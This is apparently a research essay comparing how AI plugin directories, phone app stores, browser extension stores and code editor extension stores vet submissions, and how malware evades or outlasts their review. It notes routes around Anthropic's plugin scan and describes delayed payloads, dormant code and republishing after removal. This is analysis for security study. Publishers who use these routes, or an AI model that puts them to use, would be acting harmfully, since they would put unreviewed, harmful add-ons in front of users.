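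Novaknown's opening sentence is wrong, though, as a statement about all of Claude's add-ons. Anthropic runs a security scan on every version of every plugin submitted to its public directory, whatever plan the user has. Novaknown doesn't mention that scan. It quotes the directory's terms, under which Anthropic has no obligation to monitor what developers list. But those terms also allow Anthropic to test any item at any time, and Anthropic commits to initial and ongoing reviews in its directory policy.

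A small company is therefore better protected when it installs from the public directory than when an employee uploads a folder found elsewhere. Even for enterprise customers, the scan skips tool servers, anything already in the organisation when scanning was switched on, and organisations with certain privacy settings, such as those that manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says the scan also doesn't cover skills uploaded through the programming interface that developers use to build their own products.

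These exceptions complicate any ranking of marketplaces by strictness, because such a ranking would miss the most lenient route into Claude. Without turning to another marketplace, a publisher whose plugin fails Anthropic's directory scan can persuade an employee at a company on a smaller plan to upload the same folder, or give users the web address of a tool server to add as a custom connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

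### Rules that keep out lawful products

Every large operator excludes some harmless products as well. OpenAI's directory requires a plugin to offer something that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, don't already do. Plugins can sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital products, and they can't transfer money. Anthropic also bars software that moves money, along with tools that mainly generate images, video or audio. Fraud is an obvious reason for the limits on payments. The rule against duplicating built-in functions protects users from clutter and OpenAI from competitors inside its own product.

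An honest developer of a payments agent has to list it elsewhere, such as on ClawHub, which has a finance category that covers payments and banking. A concentration of payment tools there would therefore not by itself be evidence of evasion.

Phone app stores leave some of the vetting to app developers. Apple's review guidelines let an app offer chatbots and plug-ins that aren't part of the app Apple reviewed, but they hold the developer responsible for all of them and require a way for users to report problems. In November 2025 Apple added a requirement that apps tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with outside AI services. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Under both sets of rules, the developer of an agent app that contains its own store has to vet what the store lists, and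 the quality of that vetting depends on what the developer can manage.

Anthropic reserves the right to remove any item at any time for any reason, without liability to its developer. It allows one appeal against each refusal or rejection of a plugin, but a publisher who edits a rejected plugin before appealing loses that right. At OpenAI, a publisher appeals a rejection by replying to the email that announced it. A publisher whose folder GitHub takes down has to use GitHub's appeal process, because the decisions of an index are separate from those of the service that hosts the files.

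### WhatsApp and general-purpose chatbots

The best-known dispute about whether an admission rule is really aimed at rivals concerns WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, lets businesses automate their messaging through a paid interface, the WhatsApp Business Platform. AI companies used it to offer their assistants as WhatsApp contacts. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT that way.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar providers of AI assistants when the AI is the main product on offer. Existing providers had until January 15, 2026, to comply. A travel company could still use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings, because the AI only supports its business. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that ChatGPT and Copilot would leave the platform, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed.

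Meta's stated reasons were that it had built the platform for customer service and business updates, and that general-purpose chatbots generated more messages than its systems were designed to carry. It also rejected the idea that WhatsApp is an app store. It argued that losing WhatsApp did not shut AI companies out of the market, because they can reach people through real app stores, their own websites and deals with other firms.

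Competition authorities were not persuaded. Italy's authority, the AGCM, was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended that investigation to the new terms in November 2025, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case on December 4, 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Brazil's authority, CADE, ordered a suspension in January 2026, and Meta exempted Brazilian phone numbers from the ban, as it had done for Italian numbers.

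In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta formal objections. Its preliminary view was that Meta probably dominates consumer messaging in the area and that WhatsApp is an important way for AI assistants to reach people. The Commission also provisionally concluded that it should order interim measures, because waiting for a final decision could do lasting damage to smaller rivals. In March 2026 Meta offered to let competing assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. The investigation was still open at that point, and no authority had made a final finding that the ban was illegal.

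Meta's offer to charge for access suggests that it could have dealt with the load less drastically. A price per message makes heavy users pay for the capacity they use, though a high enough price can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. Meta's stronger argument is that people can install ChatGPT on the same phone in a minute. The authorities reply that an assistant inside an app people already open all day has an advantage that a separate app can't match, and that only Meta now has that advantage.

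Safety played little part in Meta's case. Its WhatsApp terms allow or exclude chatbots based on whether AI is the main product, so a careless customer-service bot could stay while a carefully tested assistant had to leave. If assistants moved from WhatsApp to Telegram after January 2026, the move would resemble the displacement of harmful software after a security crackdown, but it would not be evidence of such displacement.

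### What written rules leave out

A marketplace can require human review of every submission whether its reviewers spend an hour or forty seconds on each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw don't give refusal rates in their rules, though an attacker comparing marketplaces would most want to know those rates. ClawHub automatically warns some publishers when its daily abuse checks reach a threshold, and may automatically ban them if the next check after the warning's deadline reaches it again, but it doesn't publish the threshold.

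Labels can mislead in the same way. In skills.sh's *claude-verifier* (2026), an outside auditor passed a skill with a risk level of "safe" but also tagged it for outside downloads, running commands and unsafe handling of credentials. The auditor's explanation is reasonable, since the skill uses an access key only to contact a service the user names. But another auditor could refuse the skill because of the same tags, and auditors on skills.sh often disagree. In Holzbauer and colleagues' comparison of five scanners, 6,032 of the 8,402 flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

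## Evidence from phone app stores

A store's written rules don't show how well it applies them. Phone app stores have reviewed software since 2008, and Android users can choose among many of them, so researchers have been able to compare what the stores promise with what they list.

### How the stores came to review apps

Apple opened the App Store in 2008 and decided which apps could enter. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, wanted iPhone owners to have the range of programs available on a PC without the malicious ones. According to the *Epic v. Apple order* (2021), the first selection had 500 apps. Apple published its guidelines in 2010. By 2021 the store had about 2 million apps, and any app that complied with the guidelines could enter.

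Android was more open from the start. Google let developers publish in its store without prior review, and users could change a setting to install apps from elsewhere. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market* (2012) reports that a 2011 search of 204,040 apps from five Android stores found 32 malicious apps in Google's store and 179 in the other four. Google announced an automated scanner for its store in 2012, and in 2015 it said that people had begun reviewing apps before publication. Meanwhile, the number of alternative stores grew. In *AndRadar*, Lindorfer, Volanis and colleagues counted 89 in June 2013.

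### What the Epic v. Apple trial revealed

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020 over its 30% commission and its ban on rival app stores. Apple defended the ban partly on security grounds, so the trial produced unusually detailed evidence about App Review, Apple's process for checking apps.

Apple received 4.8 to 5 million submissions a year and rejected 33% to 36% of them between 2017 and 2019, according to trial exhibits described in AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*. The head of App Review testified that Apple rejected 40% in 2020, including 215,000 submissions for privacy violations, Courthouse News reported. Apple had about 500 human reviewers, who would have about 12 minutes per submission if each worked 250 eight-hour days a year. Many submissions are updates to existing apps, and Apple testified that some reviews take hours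 and others up to a minute.

Apple reported rejecting more than 1.9 million of 7.7 million App Store submissions in 2024, about a quarter. Google reported blocking 2.36 million apps from Google Play that year for breaking its policies. Both figures are self-reported and cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they don't show how many attackers tried to get in.

The trial produced less evidence about how often reviewers make mistakes. Apple's former head of App Review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered relatively small. Her order doesn't separate harmful apps that got in from good apps that reviewers rejected, so 15% isn't the chance that a malicious app passes. Apple may not have known that chance. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, acknowledged that it had tools to collect malware data on Macs but not on iPhones. The head of Apple's fraud-engineering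 unit said in a deposition that his team thought App Review was inadequate against malicious actors.

On August 3, 2020, Epic submitted a Fortnite update to Apple's App Review with a dormant payment option that bypassed Apple's commission. Epic's security staff had already tried to break into the code to make sure Apple's reviewers couldn't discover its purpose. Apple approved the update. On August 13, Epic switched the option on from its own servers, and Apple removed the game within hours. Apple only found out because Epic wanted publicity, which a thief using the same method would have avoided.

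The two sides also disagreed about what human review adds. James Mickens, Epic's security expert, testified that App Review provides "minimal additional security benefits" beyond the phone's operating system, according to Courthouse News. The operating system confines each app and asks the user before granting access to photos or the microphone. Federighi replied that a malicious app can persuade the user to agree. A fake dating app, for example, could ask for access to photos, encrypt them and demand a ransom. The judge agreed with Apple on this point, finding that a person can check whether an app matches its description and whether a tic-tac-toe game has a reason to use the camera.

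The judge also found that having many stores gives malware more chances, since an attacker needs only one store to accept it. But Android also confined apps less tightly than the iPhone did, so she did not conclude that its extra stores made it less safe. Mickens argued that more stores would mean more people examining each app. Apple's expert, Aviel Rubin, argued that each store would learn less about attackers. The judge found both effects plausible and had no evidence about which was larger. She concluded that Apple could review apps that other stores distribute, and Apple has since done so by notarising apps from rival iPhone stores.

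### Claimed vetting and measured malware

China restricted Google's services in late 2010, so Android users there get their apps from stores run by phone makers, web companies and specialist firms. For *Beyond Google Play* (2018), Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 6.2 million apps in August 2017 from Google Play and 16 Chinese stores that together served more than 98% of active users in China. They registered as developers with every store and read its policies. They also scanned the apps with VirusTotal, which uses more than 60 antivirus programs, and counted an app as malware if at least ten flagged it. About eight months later they checked how many of those apps were still listed.

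The table sets each store's claims beside its results. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Store | Claimed vetting | Stated review time | Malware, % of apps | Malware removed after eight months, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | With human checks | Hours | 2.1 | 84 |
| Huawei | With human checks | 3–5 days | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Lenovo MM | No human checks mentioned | 2 days | 7.5 | 22.8 |
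| Wandoujia | No human checks mentioned | 1–3 days | 8.0 | 34.5 |
| 25PP | No human checks mentioned | 1–3 days | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Xiaomi | With human checks | 1–3 days | 9.1 | 32.5 |
| Meizu | With human checks | 1–3 days | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| HiApk | None | – | 11.1 | – |
| Tencent Myapp | With human checks | 1 day | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| AnZhi | With human checks | 1–3 days | 11.4 | 27.6 |
| Baidu | No human checks mentioned | 1–3 days | 12.2 | 24.0 |
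| 360 | No human checks mentioned | 1 day | 12.4 | 43 |
| LIQU | No human checks mentioned | – | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| App China | With human checks | 1–3 days | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| OPPO | With human checks | 1–3 days | 16.4 | – |
| Sougou | No human checks mentioned | 1 day | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| PC Online | None | – | 24.0 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues report an average malware share of about 10% in the Chinese stores, though a simple mean of the 16 percentages is closer to 12%. They write that removals in the Chinese stores ranged from 0.01% to 34.51%, but their table lists 43% for the 360 store.

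A store's written vetting rules were a poor guide to how much malware it had. The seven Chinese stores that claimed human checks averaged 11.1% malware, and so did the seven that claimed vetting without mentioning people. Of the two that claimed no vetting, PC Online had the highest share of malware of any store, nearly one app in four, while HiApk ranked in the middle. Tencent claimed to inspect every submission by hand and still had five times Google Play's share. An attacker would have learned little from these policies about the chance of getting malware listed.

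Some details of how a store vets apps may matter more than its general claims about vetting. Huawei reportedly had a large inspection team and took the longest to review apps. Lenovo let only registered companies publish. These two stores had the lowest malware shares in China, although Wandoujia let anyone publish and did nearly as well as Lenovo. Wang and colleagues suggest that phone makers have a brand to protect, but OPPO is also a phone maker, and its malware share was more than three times Huawei's.

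A store's malware share also depends on how often it lets harmful apps in and how quickly it removes them. A store with weak entry checks could have as low a share as a stricter one if it removed malware faster. Google Play's removal rate was far higher than the other stores', so its low share doesn't prove that its initial review was better.

### A high rate and a large share

A store with a low percentage of harmful apps can still be where most people get them. Even in the Chinese comparison, Google Play had more harmful apps (roughly 38,000, or 2.1%) than PC Online (about 32,000, or 24%), because Google Play was so much larger.

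Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied apps installed on phones instead of apps listed in store catalogues. They used records from the security company NortonLifeLock covering 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records usually showed which program had installed an app, so the researchers could trace it to a store, a web browser or software that came with the phone. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it. The flagged files included malware, but 60% were potentially unwanted software, such as apps with abusive advertising.

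| How the app arrived | Share of all installs, % | Share of unwanted installs, % | Unwanted share of the channel's app files, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2 | 67.5 | 0.6 |
| Alternative stores | 5.7 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Restored from a backup or old phone | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Opened by hand with an installer program | 0.7 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Installed by software that phone makers or carriers added | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
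| Web browser | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 3.8 |

The last column shows the rate, by which alternative stores were about five times as risky as Google Play. The column before it shows volume, and more than six times as many unwanted installs came through Google Play as through all the alternative stores together. The rate is the useful figure for choosing where to get an app, but reducing total harm would mean directing most of the effort at Google Play, even though it has the best defences.

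Kotzias and colleagues counted each app file once, however many people installed it. Weighting by installs gives a different rate, which is a channel's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs. By that measure, an install from an alternative store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The software that phone makers and carriers add looks fairly mild when measured by files, but each app it installed was roughly 20 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Users hadn't chosen a lenient store in those cases, because the installer came with the phone, often with privileges that stopped them from removing it.

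The volume figures fit the earlier calculation, in which a store's large audience outweighed its strictness. Kotzias and colleagues think publishers of unwanted apps have a strong incentive to get into Google Play. Some publishers also spread their risk across several developer accounts. One company with flagged apps used at least six on Google Play, so that losing one would not remove all its apps.

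Another finding comes closer to showing who avoids the strict store. Android apps carry a digital signature, and the Android project publishes test keys that anyone can use to sign an app. Google Play refuses apps signed with these keys because anyone else with the same key could issue a malicious update. Kotzias and colleagues found such apps on about 1.8 million phones, and some were posing as Minecraft or WhatsApp. Antivirus programs flagged 18% of the files signed with the most common key. The true share may be higher, because the researchers had scan results for only 13% of all the files in their data.

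Google Play's private key requirement probably didn't push harmful publishers towards lenient channels. A private key is free to make, so any publisher who wanted to be on Google Play could have met the requirement. Those who used the public key probably never meant to publish there, and most of their files weren't flagged.

### The same malware in several stores

Comparing percentages between stores can't show whether a particular app moved. Lindorfer and colleagues followed individual apps and also tested some stores directly. In July 2013 they submitted known malware to seven alternative stores, stating in each listing that the app was malicious and that nobody should install it. Despite these notices, some stores, including andapponline, neither refused nor removed samples from ten known malware families. The test measured the stores' leniency, but it doesn't show that attackers knew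 which stores were this careless.

The tracking system AndRadar started from a list of suspected malware and searched 16 stores each day for apps with the same internal names. It then compared the developers' signatures and the code to judge how close each match was. From August to December 2013 it followed about 20,000 apps and recorded 1,665 deletions, 1,281 of them from Google Play. In 91% of cases, the store listed the app, antivirus programs later flagged it, and the store then deleted it. Google Play took tens of days to delete apps after they were flagged, and two Chinese stores, App China and AnZhi, were slower.

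The researchers labelled another 131 deletions, or 8%, "possibly malware hopping". Their introduction describes these as apps that their developers republished elsewhere after one store had deleted them, which would be displacement. But their method counted any app that appeared in a store after antivirus programs had flagged it, whether or not another store had removed it, so the 8% can't be used as an estimate of displacement. The sample also includes only deleted apps, so it leaves out malware that moved to a store that never removed it.

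In one example, a tampered version of a game called King Pirate appeared in four stores during 2012, and antivirus programs began to flag it that December. It reached a fifth store, 1mobile, in July 2013 and was downloaded more than 25,000 times there, far more than in any of the other four. Only Lenovo's store deleted it, in October 2013. Since no store had removed the app when it reached 1mobile, its publisher, or whoever had copied it, was adding a store rather than moving after a removal.

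It is easier to document that apps stay in other stores after Google Play removes them. Wang and colleagues visited the stores twice and found 11,623 apps that Google Play had removed between visits, that at least ten antivirus programs had flagged, and that at least one Chinese store also listed. At the second visit, more than 70% were still available in at least one Chinese store. Tencent had removed 3% of the 7,157 it had listed, Wandoujia 45% of its 5,289, and PC Online none of its 1,117. It is unknown how long the apps stayed in the Chinese stores after Google removed them, because Google may have removed some of them months before the second visit and others only days before.

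Some of these apps probably stayed because the stores had different rules about advertising. Lindorfer and colleagues recorded 1,749 deletions from Google Play in late 2013, and 1,517 of them were of apps that at least one antivirus program flagged as adware. The deletions sped up after Google banned ads in the phone's notifications.

Publishers may not have submitted the surviving apps themselves. Some Chinese stores copied apps from Google Play to fill their catalogues, and Baidu's store labelled more than 30,000 of its listings as copied this way. Agent indexes list public GitHub folders in much the same way.

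### Different users, countries and catalogues

Google Play and the Chinese stores mostly serve different people. Nearly half of the developers in Wang and colleagues' data published only in the Chinese stores, and more than half of the developers on Google Play didn't publish in any of them. An attacker can't reach phone users in China through Google Play, so malware in a Chinese store isn't evidence that its publisher preferred weaker checks.

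The mix of malware also differed between the Chinese stores and Google Play. Kuguo, the most common family in the Chinese stores, made up 12.7% of their malware and 0.6% of Google Play's. On Google Play, airpush and revmob, two families named after advertising networks, made up 44% of the malware. If the same attackers had been moving from strict stores to lenient ones, the mixes should have been more similar. The difference may simply reflect the advertising business in each country.

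Apps in the Chinese stores were also older. About 90% had last been updated before 2017, compared with 66% on Google Play. Antivirus companies had therefore had more time to identify the bad ones, and the stores had more abandoned apps to remove.

Counting malware with antivirus programs also distorts the results. Huawei's store is the worst of the 17 if one program's verdict is enough, with 57% of its apps flagged, but the best of the Chinese stores if ten programs must agree. The store called 360 required every developer to disguise their code with its own packing tool, Jiagubao, which makes an app harder to copy. Kotzias and colleagues found "jiagu" among the most common labels that antivirus programs gave to unwanted apps, and noted that such tools can cause false positives. Part of 360's 12.4% may therefore result from its own admission rule.

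The two large studies rank the stores differently. In 2017, Huawei's store had a malware share of 4.7% and OPPO's had 16.4%. In the 2019 phone data, 11.7% of the app files from Huawei's store were unwanted, the highest share among the ten largest stores, compared with 2.8% for OPPO's. The stores may have changed in two years, but the studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted everything a store listed and required ten antivirus programs to agree. Kotzias and colleagues counted what people had installed and required only four. They also had few users in China, since most of their phones belonged to NortonLifeLock customers in North America, Europe, India and Japan. Because the order of Huawei's and OPPO's stores reverses between the two samples, these rankings can't support a claim that attackers choose the more lenient stores.

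Both studies predate Google's move to require verified identities from Android developers who distribute outside its store. Google could run a better comparison than either study, because it knows which apps it has refused and its Play Protect scanner checks apps on users' phones, including those from other sources. Matching these records would show how many refused apps later appeared through another store, and how soon.

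## Evidence from browser extension stores

The phone stores served different countries and listed different apps, which made it hard to separate the effect of a store's strictness from that of its audience. Browser extensions, which add features such as ad blocking to a web browser, allow a closer comparison. Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge share most of their underlying code, so a developer can submit nearly the same file to both stores, as Adobe does with its Acrobat extension. Google and Microsoft each review their own store, and neither has to follow the other's decisions.

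Extensions can read browsing history, change what a web page shows and copy the cookies that keep a user logged in. In May 2014 Chrome on Windows stopped accepting extensions from outside Google's own store because, according to Google (2014), malware had been installing them without users' knowledge. Microsoft says in *Inside StegoAd* (2026) that it combines automated analysis with human review before it publishes any extension.

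In December 2025, Chrome's store still had many more extensions than Edge's, nearly 200,000 compared with fewer than 28,000. Edge users can also install extensions from Chrome's store.

### The same extension in two stores

*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) checked whether malware that Google had removed was still available on Edge. It used records from June 2022 to March 2025 kept by ChromeStats, a service that archives the stores every day. ChromeStats pairs extensions whose developer-written details, such as names and descriptions, are identical or very similar, and it had 6,000 pairs across the two stores. ChromeStats keeps its exact matching method secret, but the researchers came across no false matches.

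The researchers could only start from Chrome's removals, because Google publishes a reason for some removals and Microsoft publishes none. Even on Chrome, 72% of the 216,299 removed extensions had no stated reason, and 3% were labeled "malware".

In 79 of the 6,000 pairs, Google had at some point removed the Chrome copy as malware. In 43 of those 79 pairs, the Edge copy had also disappeared at some point, though some of these copies came back. Some may have disappeared before Google acted, and outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft removed them or their developers withdrew them.

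Two copies with the same version number can contain different code, so the researchers compared 586 pairs of individual versions. They began with fuzzy hashing, which gives similar fingerprints to files that differ slightly, and found some similarity in only 196 pairs. Developers usually compress their code before publishing, which changes the names in it, so two compressed copies of one program may have little text in common.

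The researchers therefore turned each program into a tree that represents its structure, stripped out the names, and counted the edits needed to change one tree into the other. Their score is

similarity = 100 × (a + b − d) / (a + b + d)

where a and b are the sizes of the trees and d is the number of edits. Two trees of 1,000 nodes that are 40 edits apart score 96. Counting edits is slow, and ten days of computing gave exact results for only 190 pairs. For pairs that they couldn't compare, the researchers used the highest score that the sizes of the trees allowed, which made them more likely to check a harmless extension than to miss a harmful one.

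They then manually examined the Edge versions that scored above 95 on any of their measures when compared with a Chrome version that Google had removed as malware. This left 28 extensions, and they confirmed that 13 were malicious on Edge. Eleven were still listed in March 2025. They had almost 134,000 users and had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome copies.

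One extension, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", collected the user's Facebook cookies every two days and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome copy on August 29, 2024. Soon afterwards, the publisher updated the Edge copy twice without removing the code that stole cookies, and that copy stayed up for more than another year.

On December 16, 2025, the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Within a day, Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them, which had 56,055 users. For those five at least, Microsoft agreed with Google about what counts as harmful but hadn't noticed the extensions. A shared list of removals could have alerted it much earlier.

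The 551-day average covers only the copies that survived, not the 43 that disappeared, so it isn't a typical removal lag. Across all 6,000 pairs, 29% of Edge copies disappeared if the Chrome copy had disappeared, compared with about 4% if it hadn't. Much of that link may come from developers who withdrew both copies.

Some of the surviving copies may not have been malicious. For seven of the 28 extensions, the researchers couldn't find clearly malicious behaviour even in the version that Google had labelled malware. Google had also reinstated 104 extensions after removing them as malware, so a store that followed its verdicts would repeat some mistakes.

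### Why the lag does not show a choice of store

The 6,000 pairs exclude publishers who compared the two stores and submitted only to Edge, because their extensions have no Chrome copy. Those publishers would show forum shopping most clearly. Chaudhry and colleagues also don't report which store listed each extension first, so an extension that reached Edge after Google removed it from the Chrome store looks the same as one that was in both stores from the start.

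Listing in both stores is the simpler explanation for most pairs. A second submission takes almost no extra work when the same file works in both browsers, and in the worked model an attacker with such a file lists it in every store, whatever its rules.

The screen recorder's publisher chose to take advantage of Microsoft's slowness when it kept maintaining the Edge copy after Google removed the other one. But it didn't need to know about that slowness when it first submitted the extension.

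The number of surviving copies could be higher than 13 if some publishers changed names to avoid being matched. Chaudhry and colleagues found that developer names differed by an average of 16.8 characters in pairs where Google had found malware, compared with 13.0 across all pairs. But the median was 14 in both groups, so the typical malicious pair looked no more disguised than the typical pair overall. A few publishers with very different names raised the average.

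### Removed extensions that return to the same store

A publisher whose extension Google removes can submit a similar one to Chrome's store again instead of moving to Edge. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) measured how often this seemed to happen in *Did I Vet You Before?*. They collected 366,617 extensions from Chrome's store between March 2020 and March 2024, along with Google's labels for those it had removed.

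To find extensions that behaved alike, the researchers listed each one's settings and the browser functions it called, partly by running its code in a simulated browser. A language model turned each list into a set of numbers, and a clustering program grouped extensions with similar numbers. The system correctly judged whether two extensions were similar in 83% of 220 test pairs.

The researchers then kept every group in which Google had removed at least one extension, which left 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72% of them, their developers had withdrawn 11%, and the remaining 17%, or 17,021, were still listed.

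About 86% of the extensions in these groups were similar to an earlier one that Google took down, and Moreno and colleagues call them "republished". In their introduction, they apply the 86% to the 17,021 that were still listed, but they calculated it over the whole group of about 101,000. They also don't make clear whether "republished" means that the copy appeared after Google removed the first extension or just at any time after the first extension was published. Of the extensions that Google took down, 59% had been listed for more than a year, so many copies could have appeared while the original was still in the store.

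Most of this was clutter. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions changed the new-tab page, typically to show a wallpaper of a celebrity, city or cartoon. Google banned sets of near-identical extensions in June 2021 and had removed almost all of these by 2024.

The 17,021 figure is also a loose estimate. Of the roughly 2,400 extensions still listed in the 65 largest groups, about 1,500 were of four kinds that the researchers couldn't confidently say broke any rule, such as apps for public kiosks and joke extensions that swap one word for another on every page. Their system also tends to group very simple extensions together because it has little information to distinguish them.

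The evidence about accounts is firmer because it rests on Google's own labels. Moreno and colleagues found 6,156 publishers with more than one extension that Google had taken down. At least 663 of those accounts were still open and had a suspect extension listed, although Google's policy is to suspend accounts for repeated violations. Extensions that Google labelled malware had stayed in the store for a median of 282 days.

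An attacker who has a live account in the largest store, and most of a year before removal, has little reason to move to another store. Studies that look for displacement between stores would miss attackers who stay in one.

### ShadyPanda's uneven split

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Koi had traced a seven-year campaign in both stores to a group it calls ShadyPanda. In 2023 the group published 145 extensions that posed as wallpaper or productivity tools, 20 on Chrome under one developer name and 125 on Edge under another. When users shopped on sites such as eBay and Amazon, the extensions secretly inserted tracking codes that earned the group a commission.

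In mid-2024 the group sent a malicious update to five other extensions, which together had about 300,000 installs. Three had been legitimate for years, and Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master. Five more extensions, on Edge, recorded the pages users visited and their searches. These had about four million installs, three million of them from WeTab. The campaign's total of 4.3 million installs covers these ten extensions but not the 145 from 2023. The group may have inflated the counts.

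The 2023 split could reflect the stores' audiences, their strictness, or how quickly they caught the group. Audience is a poor explanation. If the 145 extensions had been split in proportion to the stores' catalogue sizes in December 2025, about 127 would have gone to Chrome and 18 to Edge, almost the reverse of what happened. Catalogue size is a rough proxy for the number of users, but Chrome is also by far the more popular browser.

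Leniency is the better explanation, and it could have worked in two ways. The group may have known that Edge was easier and sent most of its extensions there. Or it may have sent the same number to both stores, and Google may have refused most of them. Google's 2021 ban on near-identical extensions gave wallpaper extensions as an example. Only Google knows how many of the group's extensions it refused, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

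Differences in detection could also explain the numbers. If Google closed the group's account after 20 extensions while Microsoft left the group's Edge account open, the group could have kept adding extensions there. Information Age reports that stores took down many of the early extensions within months, but without each store's removal dates, this explanation is as plausible as leniency.

Chrome was slower to act than Edge at the end of the campaign. When Information Age reported on the campaign, WeTab was gone from Edge but still on Chrome. A Google spokesperson told CyberGuy that none of the extensions on Koi's list was live in the Chrome store, which may mean that Google had removed WeTab by then or that the list covered only the Edge copy. WeTab's publisher denies that the extension is malicious.

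### A campaign that began on Edge

GhostPoster, a campaign that hid code inside extensions' icon files, comes closer to showing a deliberate choice of store. It started on Edge and later expanded to Firefox and Chrome, according to *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* by LayerX, a browser security company. LayerX identified 17 more GhostPoster extensions, with more than 840,000 installs in total. Some had been available for up to five years.

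LayerX doesn't explain why the group began on Edge. The group may have chosen it because review there was weak, or because it wanted to test its methods in a small store before risking them in a large one. It later moved towards the bigger stores, which is the opposite of moving to a lenient one.

Microsoft later described what appears to be the same group under the name StegoAd. At least 11 of LayerX's 17 extensions have the same IDs as extensions on Microsoft's list. Microsoft counted 119 extensions on Edge, about 2.6 million affected users and more than 90 throwaway developer accounts. Paganini (2026) reported in *StegoAd* at the end of June that Microsoft had shut the campaign down.

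Most of the extensions did what they advertised, such as blocking ads or translating text. The harmful code did not run until three to five and a half days after installation, long enough to outlast an automated test, and some versions then ran it only one time in ten. When Microsoft removed extensions, the group changed its servers, encryption and extension format and continued in the same store. Like Chrome's repeat offenders, the group adapted to pass the store's checks rather than moving to a more lenient store.

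### What removal does to installed copies

Whether installed copies keep running after a store removes an extension depends on the browser.

| Browser | Malware or serious risk | Other rule violations | Withdrawn by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Disabled automatically | Warning; the user can remove it or hide the warning | Warning; the user can remove it or hide the warning |
| Firefox | Blocked; the user can't switch it back on | Disabled; the user can switch it back on | – |
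| Edge | In the StegoAd case, an alert asking the user to remove it | – | – |

Chrome introduced its warnings in version 117, released in 2023. Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page* explains that Chrome delays them while a developer has time to fix a problem or appeal. Sophos reported that after Google suspended 500 malicious extensions in an earlier case, Chrome disabled the installed copies and marked them as malicious, but users still had to uninstall them.

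Firefox has the strictest measure in its written policy. When its maker, Mozilla, blocks an extension, users can't override the block, according to Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process*. But Mozilla decides whether to block an extension separately from whether to remove it from the store. LayerX wrote that after Mozilla and Microsoft had removed the GhostPoster extensions, installed copies stayed active until users deleted them.

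These differences make removal lag more harmful than a count of listings suggests. When Google labelled the screen recorder as malware, Chrome would have disabled the copies its users had installed. Edge users had the same cookie-stealing extension. Its publisher updated it twice more, and the Edge store went on listing it for more than a year.

Moreno and colleagues found that a publisher can also avoid Chrome's strongest measure, disabling installed copies, by withdrawing an extension before Google identifies it as malware. Their groups of suspect extensions included 11,237 that developers had withdrawn themselves. Many of those developers may have had innocent reasons, but a malicious developer who withdrew an extension in time could keep every user who ignored the warning.

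## Evidence from code editor extensions and chatbot plugins

Browser users can often install extensions from more than one store, but programmers usually get theirs from the one store the editor's maker has chosen. A publisher that wants to reach users of every editor has to list in both main stores, whatever it thinks of their rules.

### Two stores for nearly the same editor

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor. Other companies have built editors on its open-source code, including the AI coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, and these run most of the same extensions. They can't use Microsoft's store, the Visual Studio Marketplace, because its terms limit it to Microsoft's own products (Markovic, 2026, *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*). Instead, they use Open VSX, a free store managed by the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source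 software.

Microsoft automatically scans extensions before publishing them, according to Datadog Security Labs. Open VSX mostly investigated bad extensions after someone reported them, until the Eclipse Foundation announced pre-publication checks in *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*. Open VSX publishers must sign an agreement and attach a licence, but neither step tests the code.

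The publisher of an extension found only on Open VSX may have chosen that store for its weaker checks, or to reach people who use AI coding tools, who can't get extensions from Microsoft's store.

### TigerJack

Koi, the security company that traced the ShadyPanda browser extensions, followed another publisher from early 2025, which it named TigerJack, and linked it to at least 11 extensions under three accounts. The two most successful, C++ Playground and HTTP Format, did what they advertised. C++ Playground ran and formatted C++ code, but it also sent the user's code to outside servers half a second after each change. HTTP Format tidied files of web requests, but it also used the computer's processor to mine cryptocurrency. Three extensions under a second account fetched new code from TigerJack's server every 20 minutes and ran it, so TigerJack could change what they did without submitting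 an update to any store.

Microsoft removed C++ Playground and HTTP Format after more than 17,000 downloads. It also removed several extensions with no malicious code, because they belonged to the same accounts. Koi thinks TigerJack planned to add malicious code to these extensions once they had gained users.

Both extensions were still on Open VSX when Koi published its findings, which Koi says was months after Microsoft had removed them. *Thousands Hit by Malicious VS Code Extensions Stealing Source Code* (Underhill, 2025) covered the findings on October 15, 2025. On September 17, TigerJack had published five more extensions in Microsoft's own store under a new account, including one that repackaged the code of C++ Playground.

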